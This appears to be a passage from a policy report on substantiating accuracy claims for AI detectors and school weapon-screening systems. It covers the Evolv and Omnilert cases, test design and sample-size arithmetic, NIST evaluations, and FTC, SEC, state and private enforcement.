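The settlement let some schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023, a remedy that divided the commissioners. Schools were not eligible if they had first run a pilot of at least 30 days or had bought 15 or more units. Cera and Koppelman report that the eligible customers provided about 4 percent of Evolv's recurring revenue, and they found little sign that many would leave. A fund affiliated with their publisher, Hunterbrook Media, held Evolv shares at the time, so it stood to gain from good news about the company. But Cera and Koppelman name their sources, some of whom had tested the scanners themselves.

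Lawrence Fernandez, head of security for the Madera school district, had law enforcement officers carry "every weapon imaginable" through Express and was satisfied. He said Evolv had told him that small knives could pass at lighter settings. Bryan DalPorto, his counterpart in Niagara Falls, liked that Express, unlike an ordinary metal detector, shows guards where on the body an object is. After a pilot in Alexandria, Virginia, 50 percent of nearly 1,900 people surveyed thought Express had made schools safer and 27 percent disagreed. Forty-seven percent wanted to keep it and 33 percent did not. Eighty-four percent disagreed that screening took too long.

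These customers may be right that the scanners are worth having. A scanner with many false alarms can still be faster than searching every bag, and a student who expects a search may leave a knife at home. In Prince William County, the number of weapons found, excluding firearms, fell by 72 percent in the first school year with Evolv. Scanners should detect more of the weapons that students bring, so the drop suggests that students brought fewer. However, the previous year could have been unusual, or students could have found another way in.

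Deterrence is also a different claim from detection. A scanner that missed four knives in ten could still deter students who believed it caught them all. The Prince William figures might therefore support the claim "fewer weapons reported after installation", but not "detects all weapons". Customer satisfaction can't support the second claim either, because a school notices false alarms every morning but usually learns of a missed weapon only when someone uses it. NBC Chicago reports that the school district in Utica, New York, canceled its contract after a stabbing in 2022. Rachel Greenstadt, a computer scientist at New York University, told Cera and Koppelman that the gains from such systems are real, but that "there's still a big gap between the promises and the reality".

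### The bag of chips at Kenwood High School

Software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, searches the footage from a school's existing cameras for objects that resemble firearms. It can therefore spot only visible guns, but nobody has to walk through a scanner. Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland introduced it in 2023 and later connected it to more than 7,000 cameras.

On October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Omnilert's software flagged the object in his hand as a possible gun, with a probability of 90 percent according to a lawsuit the students later filed. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that Omnilert's monitoring staff reviewed the alert and forwarded it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) leaves out this step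 and describes an automatic alert that the district's safety staff were the first to check.

The district's staff and a police representative recognized the mistake and had canceled the 7:04 p.m. alert by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the original alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. The lawsuit alleges that police pointed guns at four teenagers, made them kneel, handcuffed them and searched them.

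Maryland's inspector general for education found that the position and angle of Allen's hand, not the chip bag alone, had triggered the alert, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal had opened the alert from a text message and zoomed in on the video. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation. Investigators could not confirm the district's statement that it had trained administrators in person before activating the system, because nobody supplied attendance records.

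Omnilert expressed regret but said that the technology had worked as intended. Its spokesperson, Blake Mitchell, blamed the lighting, the bag's coloring and the way Allen was holding it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. Omnilert would not release the image, citing its privacy policy. Allen, who said police had shown him the image, told The Baltimore Banner that "it looked like a bag of chips".

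The company has a point, since it designed the system to send doubtful images to people, and people stopped this alert within two minutes. But this defends the process and is little evidence of accuracy. Omnilert's reviewers, who were part of the monitoring the district bought for $560,000 a year, let the image through. If a seller advertises human review, a buyer needs to know the error rate of the reviewers as well as that of the software.

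The inspector general reported that Omnilert's monitoring system filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. If both rates apply to the same period, 10,000 flagged objects would produce about 400 alerts for the district and fewer than four calls to the police.

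The students conclude in their lawsuit that more than 99 percent of the alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this figure is too high, because some alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. Still, anyone who read Allen's 90 percent score as a 90 percent chance that he had a gun would have been badly misled. The number of cameras makes false alarms hard to avoid. If each of 7,000 cameras produced only one false alert every three years, the district would still receive more than six a day. A month after the Kenwood incident, Hoodline (2025) reported that police had searched another county school, Parkville High, after an Omnilert alert and found no weapon.

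Allen is Black, and his grandfather suspects that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software analyzes objects and not a person's race or sex. That is weak support for the finding, because software with no information about race can still make more errors for one racial group.

Four students sued Omnilert, the county, and school and police officials on November 17, 2026. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes their complaint that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". They are suing Omnilert for negligence, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them. They also want a court to stop the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations.

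Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, where a 17-year-old killed a fellow student in January 2025. The company's software was allegedly running but did not identify his handgun before he fired. An injured student sued in May 2026, arguing that Omnilert had not adequately disclosed how camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of a weapon limit detection. No court has ruled on that claim. If the claim is right, the school could have learned little about detection in its own hallways from a rate measured with guns held in clear view of a camera.

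## What evidence should count

The FTC's settlements with detector companies require evidence for future performance claims, but they do not set a minimum number of test items or a maximum error rate. They leave those questions to professionals in the field, who have not resolved them. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the standard of evidence for AI performance claims as still under development. Statistics can show how large a test has to be, but whether the test supports the advertisement also depends on what the company tested and who controlled the results.

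### What existing orders require

The FTC's final Workado order, issued in August 2025, covers any tool sold to detect AI-made text or images. Workado needs evidence "sufficient in quality, quantity, and timeliness" both when it first makes a claim about how well such a tool works and every time it repeats the claim, so a test from 2025 may not support the same claim in 2027. It must also consider the test alongside all other relevant and reliable evidence, which should stop it from citing its best result and ignoring a worse one.

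The order then lists the records Workado must keep, which together look much like an outline of a sound test. They include documents on why the company chose its methods and measures, how it kept training data out of the test, how it processed the data, and why the data suit "the expected use cases". Workado's original claim would have failed on that last point. The company must also keep contrary test results and customer complaints for five years after it last makes a claim. These are only duties to keep documents, but a company with no record of how it separated training from test data would struggle to show that its test was reliable.

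Workado does not have to publish any of this. In the Federal Register, the FTC described a requirement to post a statement of the evidence on a product's web page within a day of making a claim. Neither the FTC's proposed order of April 2025 nor the final order contains that requirement, although both mention a provision titled "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence". When the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to make Workado disclose its tools' efficacy on its website, the agency declined.

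IntelliVision's order, in the text that the FTC put out for comment in December 2024, is stricter than Workado's in one respect. It requires "competent and reliable testing", while Workado may sometimes rely on other evidence that experts accept. IntelliVision must record the dates, methods and results of its tests, the source and number of images, and the number of different people in them. Counting people separately is a sensible requirement because the company allegedly counted altered pictures of 100,000 people as millions of faces. IntelliVision must also record any demographic information it collected. The order does not require it to collect any, but it could hardly support a claim about racial bias without that information.

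Under the IntelliVision order, if the company relies on an outside test and cannot reasonably get all the records, it only has to keep those it can get. This makes independent testing easier to use, but the company might then be unable to explain which images the tester chose.

Pieces promised Texas that it would disclose more about its accuracy figures, which should let a hospital see what the company means by a "severe hallucination". Neither FTC order gives customers a comparable right.

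None of the three settlements sets a sample size or a maximum error rate. Leaving out a maximum makes sense because a seller who truthfully advertises a 60 percent detection rate deceives nobody. A single sample size would not suit all claims, since "under 1 error in 100,000" needs about a thousand times as much evidence as "under 1 in 100". The FTC also refused to require independent tests of Workado's tools, reasoning that the ban on unsupported claims was enough protection and that a company's evidence may include such tests. Companies must therefore work out for themselves how much testing is enough.

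### Designing the test

Suppose a company wants to tell high schools that its essay detector is "98 percent accurate". Before testing, it should write down a claim that the test could prove wrong. The claim has to specify a detection rate and a false-positive rate, whether an essay that a student wrote and AI polished counts as AI-written, and whether the company is counting essays or students. If the company decides these things after seeing the results, it can pick whichever definition gives the best number.

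The company then needs essays like the ones schools will submit, with the same lengths, subjects and file formats. It must also know who wrote each one, and these two needs conflict. Essays from before ChatGPT were almost certainly written by people, but the assignments are old and the detector may have been trained on them. Essays that students write in a supervised classroom are recent and reliably their own work, but they tend to be shorter and rougher than homework. The company can test the detector on both kinds and report the results separately. If the false-positive rates are similar, it has some reason to expect a similar rate for homework.

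The AI-written essays in a test need as much care as the human-written ones. A developer who enters the prompt "write an essay about *Macbeth*" a thousand times will get rather similar essays. Students give the model their teacher's instructions, ask it to sound like a teenager and change a few sentences afterwards. A test without essays produced this way would support a claim only about unedited AI writing.

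A detector may do better in testing than it would at a new school if essays on the same assignment, or by the same student, appear in both the training and test sets. Removing exact copies doesn't prevent this, so it is safer to assign all of a school's essays to one set or the other.

The company should choose its threshold on a third set of essays and keep it fixed during the test. Otherwise it could report no false positives for any detector by setting the threshold just above the highest score of any human essay. The same problem arises when a company tests many versions and advertises the best. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a government contest for text detectors in which one team submitted 92 entries in a single round. That is reasonable in a research contest, but the top score among many entries will usually be partly luck. If 92 detectors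 were all 90 percent accurate and each was tested on a different set of 100 items, the best would probably score 96 percent or higher.

Overall results can hide a high error rate in a small group. If only 100 of the human-written essays in a test come from students who are learning English, the detector could flag none of them and still have a false-positive rate of 3 percent for that group. The company should collect extra essays from any group that its detector might wrongly flag more often. It should also name the groups before the test, so that it cannot omit one with poor results later.

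Sellers should also report results for new generators separately. In the last round of the contest that Iyer and colleagues describe, one detector caught nearly everything from seven of the text-generating entries and almost nothing from four others, two of which came from the same team as the seven. Its average detection rate across the eleven would be about 64 percent, although its rate for each entry was far from that. The researchers singled out these eleven as extreme cases, so 64 percent is not the detector's overall record. A seller should therefore report the weakest result along with the average, and include at least one generator released after the detector was finished.

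For images and sound, the test should include compressed, resized and rerecorded files. The tester has to degrade genuine files in the same way as fakes, or the detector may just be recognizing the compression. If the seller's customers face people who deliberately try to evade detection, the test should include such attempts. For its own deepfake tests, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) alters synthetic faces to mislead detectors while keeping them realistic to human eyes.

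A company should retest whenever it changes the detector. To check for new false alarms, it can run the old and new versions on the same human essays and look only at the essays they classify differently. Say the new version wrongly flags ten essays that the old one cleared, and clears two that the old one wrongly flagged. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that bad for the new one would occur only about 2 percent of the time, so the update has probably made things worse. The company also needs fresh essays from AI models that students have only recently started using, even if its own software hasn't changed, because this comparison doesn't test whether the detector catches writing from those models.

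Finally, the company should disclose who paid for the test, who chose the material, who ran the software and who could edit or withhold the results. The last of these matters most, as the allegations about Evolv's weapon scanner showed. The company can remove most of the doubt by agreeing before the test that the laboratory will publish whatever it finds.

### How many items a claim needs

If a detector wrongly flags a share $p$ of human essays, and its errors are independent, the chance that it makes no errors on $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

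$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a tool's error rate were 1 percent or higher, it would have less than a 5 percent chance of making no errors on about 300 essays. A test of that size with no errors therefore supports a claim of "under 1 percent". By the same calculation, about 300,000 error-free summaries would support Pieces' claim of "<1 per 100,000".

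A single error raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A company that finds one false positive in 300 essays can claim only that its false positive rate is below about 1.6 percent.

| Errors found | 95 percent upper bound | Items needed for "under 1 percent" | Items needed for "under 1 per 100,000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 300 | about 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 475 | about 475,000 |
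| 2 | 6.3/n | about 630 | about 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | about 1,050 | about 1,050,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | about 1,700 | about 1,700,000 |

The same arithmetic applies to misses. A detection rate of "at least 98 percent" means a miss rate of at most 2 percent. To support that claim in a test, the detector would have to catch all of 150 AI-written essays, or all but one of about 240.

The company has to choose the size of the test in advance. Otherwise, it might test 300 essays and, on finding one error, add 175 more to try to meet the next row of the table. A detector with a true false-positive rate of exactly 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing the 300-essay test. If the company can extend the test once, that chance rises to about 7.5 percent, and further extensions would raise it again.

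Small tests also often fail good products. If a detector's true false-positive rate is 0.5 percent, its maker can truthfully advertise "under 1 percent". But a 300-essay test would support that claim only if the detector made no errors, which would happen about 22 percent of the time. With 2,000 essays, the detector could make up to 12 errors and still support the claim, and it would pass about 80 percent of the time. A company whose claim is true therefore has a commercial reason to run a test much larger than the minimum.

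All of these figures assume independent errors, but a detector that wrongly flags one essay by a student is likelier to flag that student's others. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of items from each source and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on items from the same source. With ten essays from each of 30 students and a correlation of 0.3, the 300 essays are worth about 81, and the upper bound is about 3.7 percent. Frames from one video and altered copies of one photograph cause the same trouble, often with a much higher correlation. This is why it helps that the IntelliVision order requires a count of people as well as images.

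Evidence for a very low error rate also depends on how reliably reviewers catch errors. If doctors reviewing Pieces' summaries overlooked one severe error in five, finding no errors in 300,000 summaries would only support a rate below 1.25 per 100,000, which is higher than the rate in the ad. To support the advertised rate, the company would need about 375,000 summaries with no errors found. It would also have to measure how often its reviewers overlook errors, for example by adding known errors to the summaries they check.

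### What each kind of evidence can support

The table lists the kinds of evidence companies use to support performance claims, from customer praise to records of daily use, starting with the weakest support for a claim about error rates. Monitoring comes last because it measures results in actual use, but it can replace a blind test only if it includes a way to find cases the tool missed.

| Evidence | A claim it could support | What it leaves open |
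|---|---|---|
| Testimonials | "Teachers at 40 schools recommend it" | Both error rates |
| The company's own test | "Caught 98 percent of AI essays in our March test" | Whether the company chose easy material or left out worse results |
| Public benchmark | "Scored higher than four rivals on this benchmark" | Performance on customers' own material |
| Independent blind test on customers' material | "An outside laboratory found a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent" | Later versions and newer generators |
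| Monitoring in use | "Last year, staff confirmed 90 percent of flags at 20 schools" | Misses, unless somebody looks for them |

Evidence from a more relevant test can count for more than evidence ranked higher in the table. The students who tested Workado's model had no reason to favor the company, but their result for abstracts was less useful to a marketing firm than an honest in-house test on sales copy would have been. Independence mainly protects against selective reporting, and it doesn't make results for one kind of text apply to another.

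Testimonials support claims about how easy the software is to use or how quickly the company answers the phone, but they provide little evidence about errors that customers can't see.

Public benchmarks are good for comparing products because every product is tested on the same items. They lose value as developers get to know them. Even a developer who never trains on the test items may keep only the changes that raise the score, until the detector performs better on the benchmark than on other material. A seller who cites a benchmark should give the date of the test and say whether the answers were already public.

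Monitoring gives the best evidence about a detector's flags but can give weak evidence about its misses. Suppose a detector correctly flags 200 essays at a group of schools and clears 10,000. Staff investigate 300 of the cleared essays, chosen at random, and find that students wrote all of them. This supports the claim that AI wrote fewer than 1 percent of the cleared essays. But 1 percent of 10,000 is 100, so the detector may have missed almost 100 AI essays and caught only about 67 percent of the total. The schools would learn more by planting essays known to be AI-written, just as a security manager can send a colleague through a scanner with a test weapon. Planted items measure the detection rate directly, but only for the kinds of items the tester thought to plant.

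### NIST's evaluations

NIST's programs for text and deepfake detectors are less mature than its facial recognition tests. The pilot contest described by Iyer and colleagues began in April 2024. It tested whether detectors could distinguish human-written from AI-written summaries of up to 250 words, all based on news articles. Eleven outside teams entered detectors in the first round and six in the third.

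The pilot was blind in that the teams did not know which summaries were human. But they ran the software themselves and sent NIST the scores, so the software tested may not match any product on sale. Iyer and colleagues also left out text that people and AI had written together, and they doubt that the findings extend beyond the material they tested. In the first round, each outside generator supplied only ten summaries, so even a detector that caught all ten would have shown only that its detection rate for that generator was at least 74 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

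NIST's main measure in the pilot was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen AI summary gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC does not depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing detectors but a poor basis for an accuracy claim. A detector that scored every human summary at 0.90 and every AI summary at 0.95 would have a perfect AUC, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would also flag every human summary as AI.

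The pilot therefore also reported Brier scores, the average squared difference between a detector's score and the right answer. One first-round entry gave GPT-4's summaries scores of almost exactly 1 and had a respectable AUC of 0.90, but its Brier score on human summaries was 0.204. Together these figures are what one would expect if it had also given about one in five human summaries a score near 1. Iyer and colleagues warn that treating such a detector's scores as probabilities would be highly misleading and cause many false positives.

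Sellers have already used NIST's evaluations in their marketing. In a post for the security company Pindrop, Sun, Afanaseva and colleagues call a NIST text evaluation "an independent, industry-recognized benchmark" for the company's methods. That description is fair, because NIST held the answers. The evaluation could support a claim about Pindrop's score on NIST's texts, but a bank could not infer from it how many fraudulent emails the company's products would catch.

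By October 2026, NIST listed challenges on text and on image watermarks as ongoing, and challenges on AI-made images and audio as upcoming. "Ongoing" overstates the text challenge's progress. NIST's *GenAI* page for it listed a dry run in September and October but no dates for the two main phases. Detectors in that challenge also have to predict what share of the public would believe a text, which is useful for studying propaganda but not for judging essays. NIST lists an AUC near 1 and a Brier score near 0 as signs of success but sets no pass mark.

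In 2022 NIST ran an Open Media Forensics Challenge that included deepfake detection, and teams uploaded their results to a public leaderboard. *2025 NIST GenAI (Pilot) Evaluation Plan for Image Discriminators* (Awad, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) sets out a newer test for AI-made images. NIST is also developing a Forensics Deepfake Evaluation program, partly to help turn laboratory prototypes into usable products. According to NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*, the US government's AI Action Plan recommends considering whether to turn the program into a formal guideline and a voluntary forensic benchmark. A voluntary benchmark would give careful sellers something to cite, but sellers of weak products could choose not to take part.

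NIST cites a 45 to 50 percent fall in performance when AI detection systems move from academic tests to operational use. The drop will differ from product to product, so a buyer should not simply halve a seller's figure. But a fall of that size makes it hard to defend an unqualified claim based only on an academic test.

### Rewriting "98 percent accurate"

The company with the essay detector could replace its slogan with test results. In a hypothetical example, it pays a university laboratory to test version 4.2 in September 2026. The laboratory uses 2,000 essays, each by a different high school student, and 1,000 AI essays, 200 from each of five current models. The detector wrongly flags 10 of the student essays and catches 980 of the AI essays.

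The false-positive rate is 0.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.9 percent. The detection rate is 98 percent, with an interval from about 97 to 99 percent. The company can report that it caught 98 percent in the test, but it can't claim to catch "at least 98 percent". It should avoid giving a single accuracy figure, because it could get any accuracy from 98 to 99.5 percent with the same detector by changing the mix of human and AI essays.

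A company could advertise, "In a September 2026 test, version 4.2 caught 98 percent of essays written entirely by five AI models and wrongly flagged 1 in 200 essays by high school students." This claim is longer than "98 percent accurate" but still short enough for a banner.

The company can put the details on the product page, provided they don't contradict the ad. It should name the five models and give the result for each. If the detector caught only 182 of the 200 essays from one model, schools whose students use that model need to know that the detection rate for it was 91 percent. The company should also give the threshold, explain how the laboratory knew who wrote the essays, and disclose that it paid for the test. If the test had no essays that students wrote and AI edited, the company has to disclose that too, because many disputes will be about such essays.

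The page can also help schools judge how likely a flag is to be correct. With these two error rates, about 91 percent of flags would be correct at a school where AI wrote one essay in 20, and about 66 percent at a school where it wrote one in 100.

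## How US agencies, states, rivals and buyers act on false AI claims

Suppose the essay-detector company keeps "98 percent accurate" on its website without running a test. The FTC can challenge the claim simply because the company has no evidence for it. A rival that loses sales, a school that bought the software or an investor who bought shares usually has to show that the figure is false or misleading. But private plaintiffs can sometimes recover money that the FTC cannot.

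| Who acts | What they must show | Who must produce the proof | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | The claim was false or misleading, or the company had no reasonable basis for it | The FTC, which can demand the company's file | An order about future claims, sometimes with money |
| State attorney general | The company broke the state's own law on deceptive trade | The state | Promises or an order, sometimes with penalties |
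| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A false or misleading statement that matters to investors | The SEC | Penalties and an order |
| Rival in federal court | A false or misleading ad that is likely to hurt the rival's business | The rival | A ban on the ad, sometimes with damages |
| Rival before the National Advertising Division | A claim that deserves review | The advertiser | A recommendation to change the ad |
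| Buyer | A misstatement that led to the purchase | The buyer | Cancellation, a refund or damages |

This table does not obviously cover a student whose essay the detector wrongly flags. She would need a different legal theory, such as the negligence claim that the Kenwood High School students brought against Omnilert.

### The FTC's other AI cases

The detector settlements are part of a larger group of FTC cases about AI claims. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, cites as an example a January 2025 order against DoNotPay over claims about what its AI "robot lawyer" could do. A seller can test whether software does a lawyer's work before advertising that it does, just as it can test a detection rate.

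Other cases have involved promises of income. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold business coaching, support services and licenses to resell them. The agency alleged that Air AI advertised "conversational AI" that could replace human customer service staff, and told buyers they would earn back tens of thousands of dollars. It also alleged that the company failed to refund customers who qualified, according to the National Law Review's summary of the charges. A settlement proposed in March 2026 would bar Air AI and its operators from selling business opportunities and from making earnings claims without adequate evidence.

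Cox Media Group, a Georgia media company, and two smaller marketing firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, told small businesses that a service called "Active Listening" used AI to pick up relevant conversations from people's smart devices and aim local ads at them. In May 2026, the FTC alleged that the service used no voice data, so the case did not depend on how the service was tested. According to the FTC, the companies were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup, and the ads did not accurately reach the areas customers had chosen.

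The companies also said consumers had agreed to the listening by accepting various apps' terms of service. The FTC said this was not consent, and that a service that worked as advertised would have broken the law by collecting people's voices without permission. The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026) reported in August that the settlement was final. The companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*.

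This was AI-washing in its plainest form, whereas Workado's detector did at least contain a trained model.

The FTC also charged MindSift and 1010 Digital Works with giving Cox the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive, because they supplied it with misleading marketing materials, sales pitches and answers to customers' questions. A company that licenses its detection model to resellers could face the same charge if it also writes their accuracy claims. That differs from only publishing a model, as the Norwegian students behind Workado's detector did.

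### The reversed Rytr order

The FTC had used the same theory more broadly against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. The agency's 2024 complaint alleged that subscribers could use the software to generate false product reviews, and the resulting order banned Rytr from offering any service that generates reviews. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* recounts that dissenting commissioners argued that "means and instrumentalities" liability did not fit the facts.

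In December 2025 the FTC set aside its final order against Rytr, concluding that the alleged facts did not amount to a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Only two of the agency's five seats were filled, according to Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* (2025), and both members voted for the reversal.

The FTC still polices accuracy claims, even though it dropped the Rytr order. The Rytr complaint was about what customers might do with the product, and the FTC said when it dropped the order that it would still pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their generative AI can do. It had also made the Workado order final in August 2025, a month after the White House published the AI Action Plan that prompted the Rytr review. But Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* notes that the plan directed the agency to review "all FTC final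 orders, consent decrees, and injunctions". That includes the orders against detector companies, which a future majority could also loosen.

### When the FTC can recover money

For many years the FTC went to federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act to make companies return money they had gained by deception. The Supreme Court unanimously ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). It held that the "permanent injunction" allowed by Section 13(b) can stop present or future violations but can't require repayment for past ones.

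The FTC can still seek refunds under Section 19, but only under narrower conditions. The company must have broken one of the agency's specific trade rules, or the FTC must first win an administrative order and then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company that sells recycled email lists as AI surveillance would find it hard to dispute that. A detector company that honestly relied on an unsuitable test has a much better defense, so it may be able to keep what it earned from an unsupported claim.

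The FTC charged Air AI under its Telemarketing Sales Rule and its Business Opportunity Rule, which opened the way to a monetary judgment. The proposed order set that judgment at $18 million but suspended most of it because the company and its operators could not pay. They owed $50,000, less than 0.3 percent of the total, according to the FTC. The three "Active Listening" companies agreed to pay a total of $930,000 to compensate Cox's customers, including $880,000 from Cox.

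The FTC usually cannot fine a company for its first violation of Section 5. Once an FTC order against the company is final, each breach of it can bring a fine of up to $53,088. If a court counted 100 unsupported ads as separate breaches, the maximum would be about $5.3 million. A company may therefore lose little beyond lawyers' fees and reputation over its first false accuracy claim, but repeating the claim after a final order could ruin it.

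State attorneys general enforce different statutes, which *AMG* did not interpret. Texas law, for example, allows a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation without an earlier order, although Pieces Technologies settled without paying one. A state may therefore have more financial leverage over a first offender than the FTC does, if it can prove its case.

### Letting Evolv's customers cancel

Two commissioners disagreed about how far *AMG* reaches when the FTC settled with Evolv, a maker of weapon scanners, in 2024. The order let certain schools cancel multi-year contracts and owe nothing more. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) supported the complaint but rejected this remedy. The contracts contained no right to cancel, so without the order Evolv could have collected all the unpaid fees from a school that left early. Holyoak thought the FTC was rewriting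 the contracts and in effect giving schools a refund. As further evidence that the agency lacked this power, she noted that Section 13(b), unlike Section 19, does not expressly mention rescinding or reforming contracts.

Ferguson thought her view "sensible" but voted for the remedy, which he placed on "the very edge" of the agency's authority. He distinguished past payments from future ones. Suppose a school has paid $70,000 a year for two years of a four-year lease. Full rescission would return both sides to their original positions, so the school could recover its $140,000, less any adjustment for its use of the scanner. The Evolv order would only free the school from paying the remaining $140,000. Ferguson considered that an ordinary injunction, because it required Evolv to stop doing something. Section 13(b) also requires a continuing violation, and he reasoned that holding schools to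 contracts won by deception was one.

Holyoak responded with the example of a dealer who misleads a car buyer into purchasing an extended warranty and a service contract. She wrote that under Ferguson's reasoning, the FTC could undo the purchase. Ferguson did not go that far, since he would have let the dealer keep any money the buyer had already paid. But his reasoning would release the buyer from future installments, and Holyoak doubted that the Supreme Court would accept even that.

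Evolv had agreed to the order, so no court had to decide who was right. If courts accept Ferguson's reading, how much the remedy helps a buyer depends on when the buyer pays. A school that subscribes by the year could save a lot, while one that paid for its scanners in advance would get nothing.

### Misleading investors

In 2024 the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions settled SEC charges of AI-washing, or making false or misleading claims about their use of AI, and agreed to pay $400,000 in total penalties, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026).

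Securities law generally prohibits false or misleading statements about facts that matter to an investor, so an untested product claim is not always a violation. If a listed company advertises an untested detection rate that later proves correct, the FTC could still object to the ad. Investors would have a weak case because the rate was correct, unless the company had also led them to believe it had done the testing.

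Conversely, a company's ads might be lawful because it has excellent evidence for them, while its financial disclosures mislead shareholders by hiding that its largest customer canceled because of false alarms.

Investors who sue for securities fraud typically also have to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly and that the deception caused their losses. Criminal prosecutors must prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt. The FTC can get an order about future ads without proving any of this. But a successful investor suit can recover substantial sums. Evolv's shareholders negotiated a $15 million settlement, while its school customers got a right to cancel their contracts.

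In June 2024 SEC staff said they would consider whether companies had a "reasonable basis" for what they told investors about AI's prospects. This guidance concerned existing disclosure duties and created no new ones. The SEC's rule for investment advisers is closer to the FTC's, because advisers must reasonably believe they could substantiate the material facts in their advertisements if the SEC asked. That rule does not cover a software company advertising a detector to schools.

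David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, told Reuters in October 2026 that "our principal concern is that people are making accurate disclosures about material information." He named no company under review. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* describes two kinds of fraud the agency's lawyers are looking for: schemes that use AI to fool people on social media, and companies' failure to properly disclose how they use AI. These remarks do not establish a new test for accuracy claims.

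An SEC advisory committee recommended in December 2025 that companies define what they mean by AI when they report to investors. The recommendation has no legal force, but it could still be useful, since a company that had to define the term might find it harder to present an ordinary metal detector as something more advanced.

### Rivals and buyers in court

Private parties cannot sue under Section 5. Businesses instead use the Lanham Act, a federal trademark law that also prohibits false advertising, and consumers rely mainly on state law. In these suits the plaintiff normally has to prove that the ad was false or misleading. Showing that the advertiser never tested a claim is usually not enough, because an untested claim may be true.

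There is a practical reason to treat private plaintiffs differently from the FTC. If lack of proof were enough for a private suit, a company could sue every competitor and make each one justify its ads, without any sign that the ads were wrong. The FTC could misuse this power too, but it has limited staff and gains no customers by keeping a seller in court.

This difference raises the plaintiff's costs. To challenge the claim "catches 98 percent of AI essays", a school district would usually have to run its own test. If it submitted 100 AI-written essays and the tool missed five, the result would be useful evidence but would leave room for argument, because a tool that really caught 98 percent would miss five or more about one time in 20. If the tool missed 50 out of 1,000, chance could hardly explain it. The company could still object that the district used the wrong kind of essay or an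 AI model released after the ad.

A vague claim counts against the seller in an FTC case but helps the seller in a private suit, where the plaintiff must first establish what "accuracy" meant to buyers. A rival suing over an implied message often needs a consumer survey to show how buyers understood it. Sellers' contracts can also keep testers from naming the products they tested, as happened with *Deepfake-Eval-2024*.

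Ads that cite tests as proof are an important exception. If an ad says "independent tests show 98 percent accuracy", a rival can win by showing that the tests do not support that conclusion, without having to prove how accurate the detector is. A seller would be vulnerable to this challenge if it promoted a tool for school essays by citing a study of research abstracts.

Rivals can also complain to the National Advertising Division, part of the advertising industry's self-regulatory system. The advertiser must then supply a reasonable basis for its claim, much as it would for the FTC. The division cannot award damages or force a company to comply, but it can refer a company to the FTC for refusing to take part or ignoring its recommendations. A small detector company that wants a larger competitor to drop an unsupported figure may be better off complaining to the division than suing.

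Buyers also have rights under contract law. As Ferguson explained in the Evolv case, a customer who signed because of a material misrepresentation may cancel the contract and seek a refund, even if the contract has no cancellation clause. That is more than the FTC obtained for the schools, but each school would have to prove the misrepresentation itself. It would be simpler for a district to put the error rates into the contract, along with a description of the test and a right to a refund if the tool fails. The district could then enforce those terms without proving deception.

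### The proposed policy on "suppression of accuracy"

In July 2026 the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* proposed extending the agency's deception theory to companies that steer their AI systems toward goals users did not choose and would not expect. President Trump had ordered the agency to explain how federal law applies when states require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs".

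Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's reasoning. AI companies have told customers, directly or by implication, that their systems are designed to do what the user asks as accurately as the technology allows. Consumers rely on this, so a company misleads them if it secretly trains a system to pursue another aim. The FTC's example is a model that distorts its answers to factual questions to correct what its developer considers "historical injustices". A company could avoid liability by disclosing the aim, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's marketing still led people to expect the most accurate answer.

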